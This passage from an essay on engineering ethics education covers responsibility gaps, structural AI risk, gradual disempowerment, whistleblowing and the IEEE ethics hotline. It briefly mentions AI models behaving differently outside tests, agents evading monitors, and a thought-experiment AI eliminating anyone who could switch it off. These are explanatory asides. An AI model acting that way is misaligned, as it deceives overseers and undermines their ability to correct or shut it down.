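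Some philosophers doubt that such gaps are common. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call general claims about them "too quick". In the example, the testers could have asked which version the filters were for, and the manager could have ordered a test of the model and filters together. If those omissions were careless, there may be no gap. But an engineer who asks only "did I do my own part properly?" would probably not notice the omissions.

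Modern AI development makes this kind of failure more likely because it divides the work among companies as well as teams. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) draws on Widder and Nafus's interviews with engineers to argue that people who build a system from separate components may take responsibility only for the ones they control and overlook harms elsewhere. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why the final user may never hear of a risk. A supplier may keep it confidential or be unaware of it, or the risk may arise only when one supplier's technology interacts with another's. In that last case, no engineer has the failed test result with which the typical case study begins.

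Job descriptions can also leave no one responsible for a product's effects on society at large. According to *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020), engineers may think they are responsible for the product's quality and safety, while managers may think they are responsible for revenue.

*Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* distinguishes a backward-looking version of the problem of many hands, where something has gone wrong and nobody knows who is responsible, from a forward-looking one, where people need to act together to achieve something. The forward-looking version matters more for catastrophic risk, since blame afterwards would come too late. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist discuss three remedies: responsibility as a personal virtue, a procedure for distributing responsibility, and the design of institutions. At the invented company, a conscientious tester might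 check the filters without being told to. The teams could also agree in advance who checks the whole system, or the company could forbid any release without a combined test. A course on individual conduct would encourage the conscientious tester but might never mention the other two remedies.

### Structural risk and competition

Companies also face outside pressure that better internal coordination would not remove. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) write that analysts usually sort AI risks into misuse and accidents. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, and so on remedies such as ethical guidelines for engineers and punishment for culprits. They add a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives affect the technology. A risk is structural to the extent that it would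 stay about the same if any one person behaved differently. They use the example of an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

The main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had deliberately turned the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

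A class on individual conduct would ask whether the engineers should have turned off the brake, and would rightly say no. But if Uber had only replaced them, the new engineers would have faced the same rivals and the same chief executive. The case is still only partly structural, since one stubborn engineer might have saved a life. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah remarks that "structural" suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Most real failures probably involve both bad incentives and bad decisions.

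Nuclear deterrence is a clearer example. It depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it easier to track missile submarines, a country might fear losing its ability to strike back and feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. A resulting war need not involve AI weapons, and the engineers who wrote the tracking software might have done excellent and honest work. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is.

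Competition among AI developers can work in a similar way. In the prisoner's dilemma from Hendrycks's textbook, two companies release their systems early even though each would prefer that both test thoroughly. Armed forces can face the same choice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a US defence policymaker, who thought his country would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage in speed. Two governments could both sincerely hold that view and still end up with the weapons, because each might act on what it feared the other was doing. Legislators and courts can change the incentives within a country through regulation and liability, but no authority has comparable power between countries.

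### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a possible catastrophe that requires neither a malicious person nor a plot by AI systems. They start from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers. In the US, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

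Suppose that AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work. The process might then go as follows:

1. Companies replace workers with AI, and those that refuse lose business to those that don't.
2. People earn less, so they have less to spend and companies have less reason to produce what they want.
3. States come to depend on taxes on AI profits rather than on people's wages, which gives them less reason to represent their citizens.
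4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture in favour of further automation.
5. People lose the means to reverse any of this.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder result, in which people remain comfortable but no longer direct the economy, and a worse one, in which AI operations outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. They think the process could end in human extinction. Expectations alone could speed it up, since people have little reason to train for work they expect AI to take over.

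A manager who buys accounting software, or an engineer who makes it reliable, would do nothing wrong by the usual standards of either job. Alignment would not solve the problem either, because a model that did exactly what its owner intended could replace an accountant at least as well as a misaligned one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of risk as unintentional, with many agents and no single defining event. It concludes that much of the risk would have to be managed downstream, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs.

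This argument rests on incentives, not data, and each step is open to dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Governments could also redistribute income while voters still have influence, although Kulveit and colleagues expect economic interests to resist. A company that lobbied to weaken voters' influence might well be doing wrong, but the scenario could happen without such a company, which makes it difficult to recognise for someone trained to look for misconduct.

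### How small risks add up

A risk that looks tolerable at one company can become very large across an industry. The numbers in this example are invented, and they are not estimates for real companies. Suppose that 20 developers each have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year. Each therefore has a 99.5% chance of getting through the year safely. Over ten years, the industry has to get through 20 × 10 = 200 such developer-years. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

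1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

An employee who considers only one company sees a risk of about 5% over the same ten years. If that company became perfectly safe and the other 19 did not change, the total risk would fall only from 63% to 61%. If all 20 halved their yearly risk, the total would fall to 39%. Individual care helps, but the large reduction comes from all the developers lowering their risk.

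Independence is a strong assumption, because developers may copy each other's methods or use the same components. The next table keeps each developer's yearly chance at about 0.5% and changes only how the failures are related:

| How the failures are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years |
|---|---|
| Independent | 63% |
| Half of each developer's risk comes from a cause that hits all 20 at once | 41% |
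| A 10% chance that all 20 rely on a flawed method, which gives each a 5% yearly risk; otherwise no risk | 10% |
| In any year, either all 20 fail or none does | 5% |

In every row, the expected number of failures is about one, counting each developer separately. Correlation lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe because the failures cluster. This is only partly reassuring, because many developers may fail at once, and there may be no unaffected developer left to help. In the last row, making one developer safe would not change the 5%.

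Competition could make each failure more likely, as well as making failures coincide. If a race led all 20 developers to cut corners and doubled each one's yearly risk to 1%, the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years would rise to 87%, assuming independent failures. The paramountcy clause doesn't limit how many companies may take the same risk at the same time. Somebody has to set a limit for the whole industry, and no engineer can do that alone.

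### McAninch and the Nazi judge

In the cases so far, good professional conduct fails to prevent harm, but it is still good conduct. McAninch accepts that professional duties, such as keeping secrets or avoiding conflicts of interest, may be stricter than those of ordinary morality. But he argues that when people fulfil these duties in the service of morally repugnant effects, their conduct loses its moral worth.

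His example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps. Heinrich Himmler, who led the SS, assigned Morgen to root out corruption. *Konrad Morgen* (Pauer-Studer and Velleman, 2015) recounts that he also prosecuted camp officers for murdering prisoners. One of his targets was Hermann Florstedt, the commandant of Majdanek. According to The Jewish Chronicle's *The only SS judge who brought Nazis to trial*, Florstedt had embezzled gold, money and furs taken from Holocaust victims and had killed the witnesses. The SS executed him in April 1945.

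In 1943 Morgen discovered the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau. He continued to bring charges of corruption and ordinary murder, and The Wire's *Ethics of a Nazi Judge* notes that he did not prosecute anyone for the extermination itself. He was diligent and brave by the standards of a criminal investigator. But an SS without thieves would still have been an organisation for mass murder, and possibly a more efficient one. McAninch's argument implies that Morgen's honesty had no moral worth if it served that organisation.

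Morgen's motives complicate the example. Pauer-Studer and Velleman write that he brought charges for lesser crimes partly to obstruct the killing, and even sought an arrest warrant for Adolf Eichmann. To that extent he was thinking about ends, and McAninch could agree that those prosecutions had moral worth. But Morgen also worked within the ethos of the SS and defended its reputation after the war.

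McAninch also acknowledges Morgen's biographers' point that he could have relied on the view that judges have broad discretion when the legal system they serve is immoral. If that view is correct, his profession already allowed him to consider ends, much as the paramountcy clause allows engineers to. His failure would then be that he took too narrow a view of his job.

The SS case is useful because almost nobody disputes that the organization's ends were evil, whereas people disagree sharply about whether advanced AI should exist. AI companies are not comparable to the SS, since a company that creates a risk of disaster while trying to make a useful product is not aiming for disaster. But McAninch writes about effects, so the company's good intentions would not settle the matter if it recklessly imposed an enormous risk on people.

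A researcher might test AI models for dangerous abilities, report every result and give colleagues fair credit. This is admirable work if the company's risks are ones that the public could reasonably accept. If the company is reckless and uses the tests mainly to reassure customers and regulators, the same work helps it to continue. But if the reckless company would fix a fault that the tests revealed, the work could save many lives. The researcher can't tell which situation applies from the quality of the tests. It would help to know whether managers have ever delayed a release because a model failed a test.

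The researcher has options besides staying or resigning. McAninch notes that a defence contractor might ask how to ensure that its weapons support only just wars, instead of whether to make weapons at all. Similarly, an AI researcher could agree to test models but refuse to help make them more capable. That choice still requires a view about what the company is doing and why, and a course limited to professional conduct would give students little practice in forming one.

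### The case for a narrow curriculum

Some people would keep macroethics out of engineering ethics courses. McAninch calls this the restrictive approach and thinks Michael Davis arguably favours it, although Davis has a fairly broad idea of professional responsibility.

One argument for limiting ethics teaching to individual conduct is that many instructors lack training in ethics and probably know even less about economics or international relations. An amateur lecture on arms races could leave students confident and wrong, while a lecture on a code of ethics can at least rely on an agreed text. Zwetsloot and Dafoe agree that structural risks require other expertise, but they conclude that social scientists and historians should join the work. A department without such colleagues can still teach the calculation for 20 developers, which needs only basic probability, and use Oxford University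 Press's textbook chapter *The problem of many hands*, which introduces that problem to engineering students.

Political neutrality is a more serious concern. Nearly everyone agrees that engineers shouldn't take bribes, but people disagree about whether governments should slow AI development. Students in a compulsory course have good reason to object if a teacher grades them on their politics. However, a course limited to individual conduct isn't neutral either, because it teaches students to treat the decision to build as settled. Teachers can grade the quality of an argument rather than its conclusion and assign strong papers on both sides. But they still influence the class through their choice of topics, for example by spending a week on gradual disempowerment and no time on what AI could do for medicine.

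Professional exams are a poor guide to everything a degree should contain, though defenders of a narrow course might also point out that these exams require little more. The body that sets the US engineering licence exams describes the later of its two exams as a test of a minimum level of competency.

The strongest argument for focusing on individual conduct is that students need guidance they can use. An engineer can learn from a code not to approve an unsafe valve, but a new graduate may learn nothing about what to do at work from a theory of competition between companies. McAninch's answer is to teach macroethical problems from the point of view of someone who has to decide. However, *Untold Stories of Future Engineers* reports Conlon's warning that microethics without attention to social structures can itself become unrealistic moralism that burdens the individual. Telling the Uber engineers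 to be braver without also dealing with the pressure on them would have been an example.

Some structural knowledge leads to practical steps. An engineer who understands the problem of many hands can ask in a meeting who has tested the model and the filters together. Before a deadline makes the question urgent, a team can agree on who may switch off a safety system. But the defenders of a narrow course have a better case when the topic is races between countries or gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, so a teacher who covers it can't honestly promise students a way to deal with it.

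## What students miss when ethics is about society and catastrophe

A student who has spent a term on arms races and gradual disempowerment may know how companies and governments ought to change but still be unprepared for a disagreement with a manager. Any course that stays at the level of society can have this weakness, whether it covers energy policy or AI. A course built around catastrophe can have other gaps, because it limits which harms students think about.

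### The engineer's next decision

Suppose a graduate joins a team that tests whether an AI model refuses dangerous requests. She discovers that the team tested only in English. The product will go on sale in thirty countries, and the draft report says only that the model passed. She has to decide whether to add a sentence about the missing languages, whether to object if her manager deletes it, and whether to refuse to sign the report if he does. As a student she wrote a good essay on international AI treaties. The essay might help her explain why the tests matter, but it would not help her decide what to do before the report goes out.

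Engineers who contacted an ethics hotline at IEEE in the 1990s had problems much like hers. Herkert mentions falsified quality tests, and flaws in design and testing that could have endangered the public.

Knowing about structures can even give an engineer an excuse. The Uber engineers who turned off the emergency brake were under real pressure, but their choice still mattered. The tester can't end competition between AI companies, but she could use one sentence in her report to tell a customer or a regulator what nobody has checked. Schiff's students, who cared about macroethical problems but couldn't connect them to their own field, might not have seen that sentence as relevant to those problems.

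Very high stakes can also distort the decision. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) warn that theories that require maximising the good can justify unethical means to distant goals. They are criticising longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, but a tester could reason in the same way. If she thinks her company is more careful than its rivals, and that whoever builds the most powerful AI will decide humanity's future, she may see silence about some missing tests as a minor wrong that keeps the company ahead. If her course had taught her only how large the stakes are, she would have little reason to distrust this argument, even though it suits her employer.

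### Who decides for society

Engineers who take up society's problems may also overestimate their own authority. Herkert's example is sustainable development, which drew wide international attention after the Brundtland Commission defined it in a 1987 report. A United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro issued a blueprint for it in 1992, and engineering bodies founded the World Engineering Partnership for Sustainable Development that year. One of the partnership's aims, according to *World Engineering Partnership, for Sustainable Development* (1993), was to redirect engineering ethics and education towards sustainability.

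In theory, sustainable development has three objectives: an ecological one, to keep the use of energy and materials within what the environment can bear; an economic one, to use resources efficiently; and a social one, to distribute them fairly, including to future generations. Herkert found that engineering organisations concentrated almost entirely on the first two. Even so, a founder of the partnership portrayed engineers as the best judges of all the knowledge the problem required. Herkert calls this a technocratic vision.

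These engineers were already thinking about macroethics, because they had looked beyond their own projects and accepted a duty to the wider world. They had not explained, though, why engineers should decide how a society shares benefits and burdens. For example, an engineer can calculate how much water a dam will supply, but the farmers downstream still have a claim to help decide whether they should lose their water.

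In 2002 several US engineering societies issued a declaration that did include the social objective, and Herkert welcomed it as a sign of maturity. But the passage he quotes says engineers "must deliver solutions" that are socially sustainable. It adds a goal for engineers without saying who else should help choose the solutions.

AI developers could easily make the same mistake. Jecker and colleagues cite a New York Times analysis which found that many technology leaders regard progress in AI as inevitable and think the people at the forefront know best how to shape it. Those people also profit from AI, so relying on them for ethical guidance creates a conflict of interest. Jecker and colleagues also cite a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, more than a third of which came from the United States and the United Kingdom and none from African or South American countries. When a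 class discusses what society should do about advanced AI, students can start answering as if they had the authority to decide.

### Present harms and unequal power

A course on catastrophic risk could leave out the harms that AI already causes. Jecker and colleagues list five kinds: biased decisions, invented information, the displacement of creative work, misinformation, and threats to privacy. For example, researchers found that the language model GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. In 2023 a US court fined a lawyer $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

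In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro try to measure how often AI safety research leaves out such harms. They used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total and overtook ethics papers. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

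Part of that contrast comes from the method. The model put each paper in a single category, and the definition of ethics research included discrimination, so a paper about racial bias would normally have counted as ethics. Silva and Oduro's point about company policies does not depend on this sorting. Most leading developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for dangers such as weapons, hacking and loss of control, but not for discrimination, though Silva and Oduro name NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions. A student who learned about risk mainly from these documents might never ask whether a medical model works equally well for all patients.

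A focus on humanity as a whole can also hide who gains and who loses. Extinction would harm everyone, but the measures that might prevent it don't affect everyone equally. For instance, a law that allowed only a few approved companies to build advanced AI might make misuse less likely, but it would also protect those companies from competitors. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy parties in the global North can use existential risk to justify "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It also argues that a focus on immediate harms doesn't adequately describe the position of the global South.

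Jecker and colleagues want the discussion to include AI's benefits, since slowing AI could also delay new medicines. Researchers have already used AI to find two new antibiotics, halicin and abaucin. Jecker and colleagues think very large benefits are at least as likely as existential harm, but they don't estimate either. They also want people to compare AI with other existential risks, such as nuclear weapons and pandemics, and respond to each in proportion.

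### Decisive and accumulative risk

Some harms that seem too small for a course on catastrophe could still contribute to a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive kind is a sudden, large-scale event, usually caused by an AI system far more intelligent than people. In a well-known thought experiment, such a system has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, so it seizes the world's resources and eliminates anyone who could switch it off. The accumulative kind is a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

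Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040:

1. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible.
2. Criminals use badly protected household devices to attack essential services.
3. Governments watch their citizens closely, and people trust them less and speak less freely.
4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments haven't managed to support the people who lost them.
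5. A cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and false reports hamper efforts to restore order.
6. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and governments are too weak and divided to coordinate a response.

Unlike gradual disempowerment, Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a sudden collapse, and it includes large harms as well as small ones. Terrorists use AI to develop deadlier germs, and an attack on three continents' power grids would be a disaster in any society. The scenario therefore better supports a narrower claim, that earlier damage can determine whether a society recovers from a shock.

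Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered from the pandemic, and the same connections helped countries share vaccines. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is a reason to monitor them and look for early warning signs, but she leaves setting thresholds to later research. Her account can help a class decide what to look for, but she doesn't estimate how likely such a collapse is.

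The distinction between decisive and accumulative risk affects which remedies students consider. For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the control of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she recommends that many bodies monitor different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. Students who know only about decisive risk would look for one dangerous system to stop, and might see no connection between catastrophe and a lesson on deepfakes or surveillance.

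### The distraction argument

Jecker and colleagues argue that existential risk attracts headlines, so people give it too much weight and neglect immediate threats. They propose a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside other concerns. Their argument that it distracts people is conceptual, and they did not test it. They cite a 2023 poll in which most of 1,600 scientists were worried about immediate problems with AI in research, such as bias and fraud. This suggests scientists had not forgotten those problems after a year of headlines about extinction.

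*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, which draws attention away from present harms. This is right only if hype is rising, talk of existential risk is a cause, and the hype distracts people. Talk of existential risk might not be a cause if, for example, companies attract investment simply because their products sell.

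Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about present harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, an online survey research service. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 3,000 split equally between the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

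One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, a second read five about its immediate risks, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same for each group. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how serious they would be.

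The headlines about existential risk had the expected effect on views of existential risk. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
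| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| Seriousness (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests, and it goes against the distraction argument. The fall of 0.42, which supports the argument, came very close to significance, but the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants in all groups also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

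This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about teaching, because the participants were not students in a course and read only five short items. They could also rate every harm as serious, whereas a course has a fixed number of weeks, so a teacher who adds a class on loss of control may have to drop one on privacy, even if students care about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

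*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey at Harvard in a setting closer to a classroom. The respondents attended a talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. Only 89 people completed both surveys, all had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. The questions were about existential risk, so the survey does not show whether anyone became less concerned about present harms. It suggests that newcomers, like many students, are the easiest to influence.

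Students can evidently worry about both social harm and catastrophe. In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), many respondents feared that AI would increase economic inequality. Those who had taken an AI class were more likely to think that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, although they may have held that view before the class.

### How far the two research fields work apart

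The distraction argument may apply more to institutions than to individuals. If researchers on catastrophic risk and researchers on present harms rarely meet, a student taught by one group may hear little from the other. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, measures this separation by tracking who co-authors papers with whom.

Roytburg and Miller collected papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, selected those that matched lists of safety or ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers. About 45% matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and 9% both. The main analysis covered the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

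Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. They also traced chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers, and could connect 16.9% of these pairs within five steps. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 21.5%, so the two fields are further apart than chance would explain.

Other results make the gap look smaller. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected within five steps, a smaller share than for pairs that crossed between ethics and safety. Just over half of the authors in the main analysis counted as mixed, because their papers matched keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people, since the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure was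 still 86.4% when the field labels were shuffled, so a network of the same shape with no divide would depend on a few people almost as much. The safety keywords included "testing" and "interpretability", so many of the safety papers may have had nothing to do with catastrophe.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the content of papers instead of their authorship. They collected 3,555 papers and used a language model to rate how far each of the 3,536 with an available full text engaged with the other field. By these ratings, 95.4% did not engage substantively, and only 59 papers tried to bring the two fields together. They call the usual pattern "disengagement" and describe it as a deliberate refusal, which seems too strong for a technical paper that had no reason to mention the other field. They also found that both fields were concerned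 about transparency and weak governance, which a single course could teach with examples from each.

### Courses limited to present harms

A teacher persuaded by the distraction argument might leave catastrophe out. In 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. A macroethics course that followed this advice could still teach students a great deal about power and justice, including how to compare a system's error rates across groups, interview the people it affects and find out who profits from it.

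These methods work best when a system is already in use. They are less useful for judging whether a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, or whether an AI agent would evade the people monitoring it. Researchers test models in advance to answer such questions before anyone is harmed, and students need to know how to interpret the results. If a model fails to produce dangerous instructions, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used poor prompts. A model that behaves well during a test may still behave differently outside it. A student who has never studied such tests can't tell whether a company's reassurance or a critic's warning is well supported.

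Safety courses can leave the opposite gap. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics. A student trained only this way could score a model on thousands of questions without learning how a hospital uses it.

The choice of texts can reinforce either gap. Roytburg and Miller point out that UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI gives robust guidance on fairness but does not cover long-term catastrophic risks. A class that used it as the main text would need other material on loss of control.

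Students have opinions about catastrophe even if their courses leave it out. *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) reports that engineering students put the probability of catastrophic consequences from AI at 46.7% on average, with answers clustered around 21% and 61%. The paper contrasts the average with AI experts' estimate of 5%, but that figure was for human extinction, a narrower outcome. The same students were mostly neutral or positive about AI's current benefits. A course limited to present harms would not help them work out whether 21%, 61% or some much lower figure was reasonable.

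Teachers could start with hazard analysis, which Jecker and colleagues recommend for existential risk from AI. It treats risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. In an AI-assisted attack on hospitals, the hazard is a model that can write the attack software, the exposure is the number of hospital systems attackers can reach, and the vulnerability depends on whether staff can treat patients while the computers are down. Students who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can still work out which of these three factors a proposed safeguard would reduce.

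## Professional societies, whistleblowing and collective action by engineers

The tester whose manager wants to delete her sentence about untested languages can refuse to sign the report, but the company may find somebody else to sign it. To change how the company tests its models, she needs colleagues, a regulator or a professional body to take up her concern. This is why Herkert looked to professional societies. They can link the individual to the profession by supporting members who get into trouble for following their code of ethics, and they can link the profession to society by taking positions on public policy.

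Support from professional societies matters because employers sometimes demote, fire or blacklist engineers who report wrongdoing. Many writers therefore think it unreasonable to expect individual engineers to be "moral heroes". Herkert's main evidence on whether societies provide this support comes from IEEE, which was known as one of the more progressive societies on ethics. IEEE built a support system over two decades and then dismantled most of it in about a year.

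### The IEEE ethics hotline

IEEE became involved after a dispute at BART, the rail system of the San Francisco Bay Area, in about 1972. Three IEEE members working on the system found unsafe practices. Their managers ignored them, so they went to BART's board, and BART soon fired them. Later investigations confirmed their claims, and IEEE filed a legal brief in support of their lawsuit, which ended in a settlement. In 1978 IEEE set up a Member Conduct Committee to discipline members who broke its code and to recommend support for those whose employers had punished them for following it. The committee soon backed Virginia Edgerton in a case about New York's emergency-call computers. But according to IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute*, it did not publicise its decision, and few members used the service for the next 18 years.

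The hotline opened in August 1996. Stephen Unger, a computer scientist who chaired IEEE's Ethics Committee in 1997 and 1998, described it in a 1999 essay. Engineers could discuss a problem, usually by email, with an experienced colleague who had volunteered. The volunteers gave no legal advice and never told anyone what to do. They received one or two queries a week, some of them serious. One engineer's company sold an infant respirator with a misplaced valve that could expose babies to dangerously high lung pressure. Another engineer worked for a hospital whose software team was behind schedule on an intensive-care monitoring system and planned to catch up by testing it less.

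The hotline volunteers told some callers that they had probably been treated badly but would do better to look for another job than to fight. Two other callers applied to the Member Conduct Committee at the volunteers' suggestion and became the first members since Edgerton to win IEEE's support.

In August 1997 IEEE's Executive Committee closed its ethics hotline because it feared lawsuits. Unger had asked other organisations about this risk. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which had about as many members as IEEE, answered more than 7,000 ethics calls a year and had never been sued over them. The committee's own task force found insurance at about $5,000 a year for $1 million of cover and recommended reopening the hotline at once. The committee rejected the recommendation in February 1998 and refused to release the task force's report.

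Later that year IEEE barred its Ethics Committee from advising individuals. It merged the two committees in 2001, and by-law I-306.6 prohibited the merged committee from inviting complaints or advising individuals. Herkert points out that IEEE's code still required members to support colleagues in following it.

Unger ran the hotline and lost the argument over it, so his account may be one-sided. In IEEE Spectrum's *Nine Ways to Restore Ethics Advice and Support to Strengthen IEEE's Tagline*, a member complained that IEEE had by then denied its members ethics advice for 20 years, and wrote that Unger's account was the only public documentation of the affair. Unger's evidence doesn't rule out a lawsuit, but it suggests that IEEE could have insured itself against one fairly cheaply.

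### Why societies prefer policy to protection

Herkert thinks corporate influence explains part of IEEE's reluctance. Many leaders of professional societies are senior engineers who have become managers, and companies often pay for their employees to take part. An ethics hotline could draw a society into disputes between its members and their employers. Davis denies any inherent conflict between being an employee and being a professional. Even if he is right, a society that depends on employers has a practical reason to avoid offending them.

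The same societies have been more willing to speak on public policy, and Herkert gives three tentative reasons. Many societies can act together on a macroethical issue, which helps them resist corporate pressure and work across borders. Such issues also affect every member, so reform-minded leaders can use them to change the culture of engineering. Finally, a society that responds well to a public problem improves the image of engineering.

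Another, simpler reason may be that backing the engineer with the faulty respirator would mean accusing a particular company, whose managers might also be members of the society, whereas a declaration on sustainable development accuses no one. Taking a public position may even suit employers, as it did when IEEE's US arm argued for limits on manufacturers' liability in 1998.

### Codes of ethics for AI developers

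AI developers need no licence, and most of the recent attempts to protect them or give them a collective voice have come from outside the professional societies. The main ones differ in what they offer an individual and in whom they bind:

| | What an individual can do | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| ACM and IEEE codes | Cite a published duty when objecting to a decision | Members of each society |
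| "Right to warn" letter, 2024 | Ask employers to allow criticism | Nobody |
| SB 53, California | Report certain dangers with legal protection | Developers of the most advanced models |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Report a wider range of dangers, if it passes | Nobody yet |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Join a public request to the US government | Nobody |

Under ACM's 2018 code, members should take "extraordinary care" to find and reduce the risks of machine-learning systems. Members should keep reassessing any system whose future risks can't be reliably predicted, or not deploy it. They also have a duty to report signs of danger, and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. The 2020 version of IEEE's code requires members to put public safety, health and welfare first and forbids them to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation.

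The tester could quote either code to her manager, and if he belonged to the society that issued it, he would have promised to follow it too. But a society's strongest penalty is expulsion, and an AI developer can work without being a member. Neither code would replace the tester's income if the company fired her.

### The right to warn

AI companies have also used contracts to keep employees quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, even though this put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

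In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, to set up an anonymous channel to the board and regulators, and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed.

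The letter asked for both of the things Herkert wanted from professional societies. Thirteen people collectively demanded protection for individuals, but they could not make any company agree. Legislators have since taken up the complaint. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley cites restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for a federal law.

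### Whistleblower law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects some of these employees when they report a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The danger must arise from a "catastrophic" risk, which Sayidali and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law also covers reports that a developer has broken SB 53 itself. It protects only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who saw a problem might have no protection under it.

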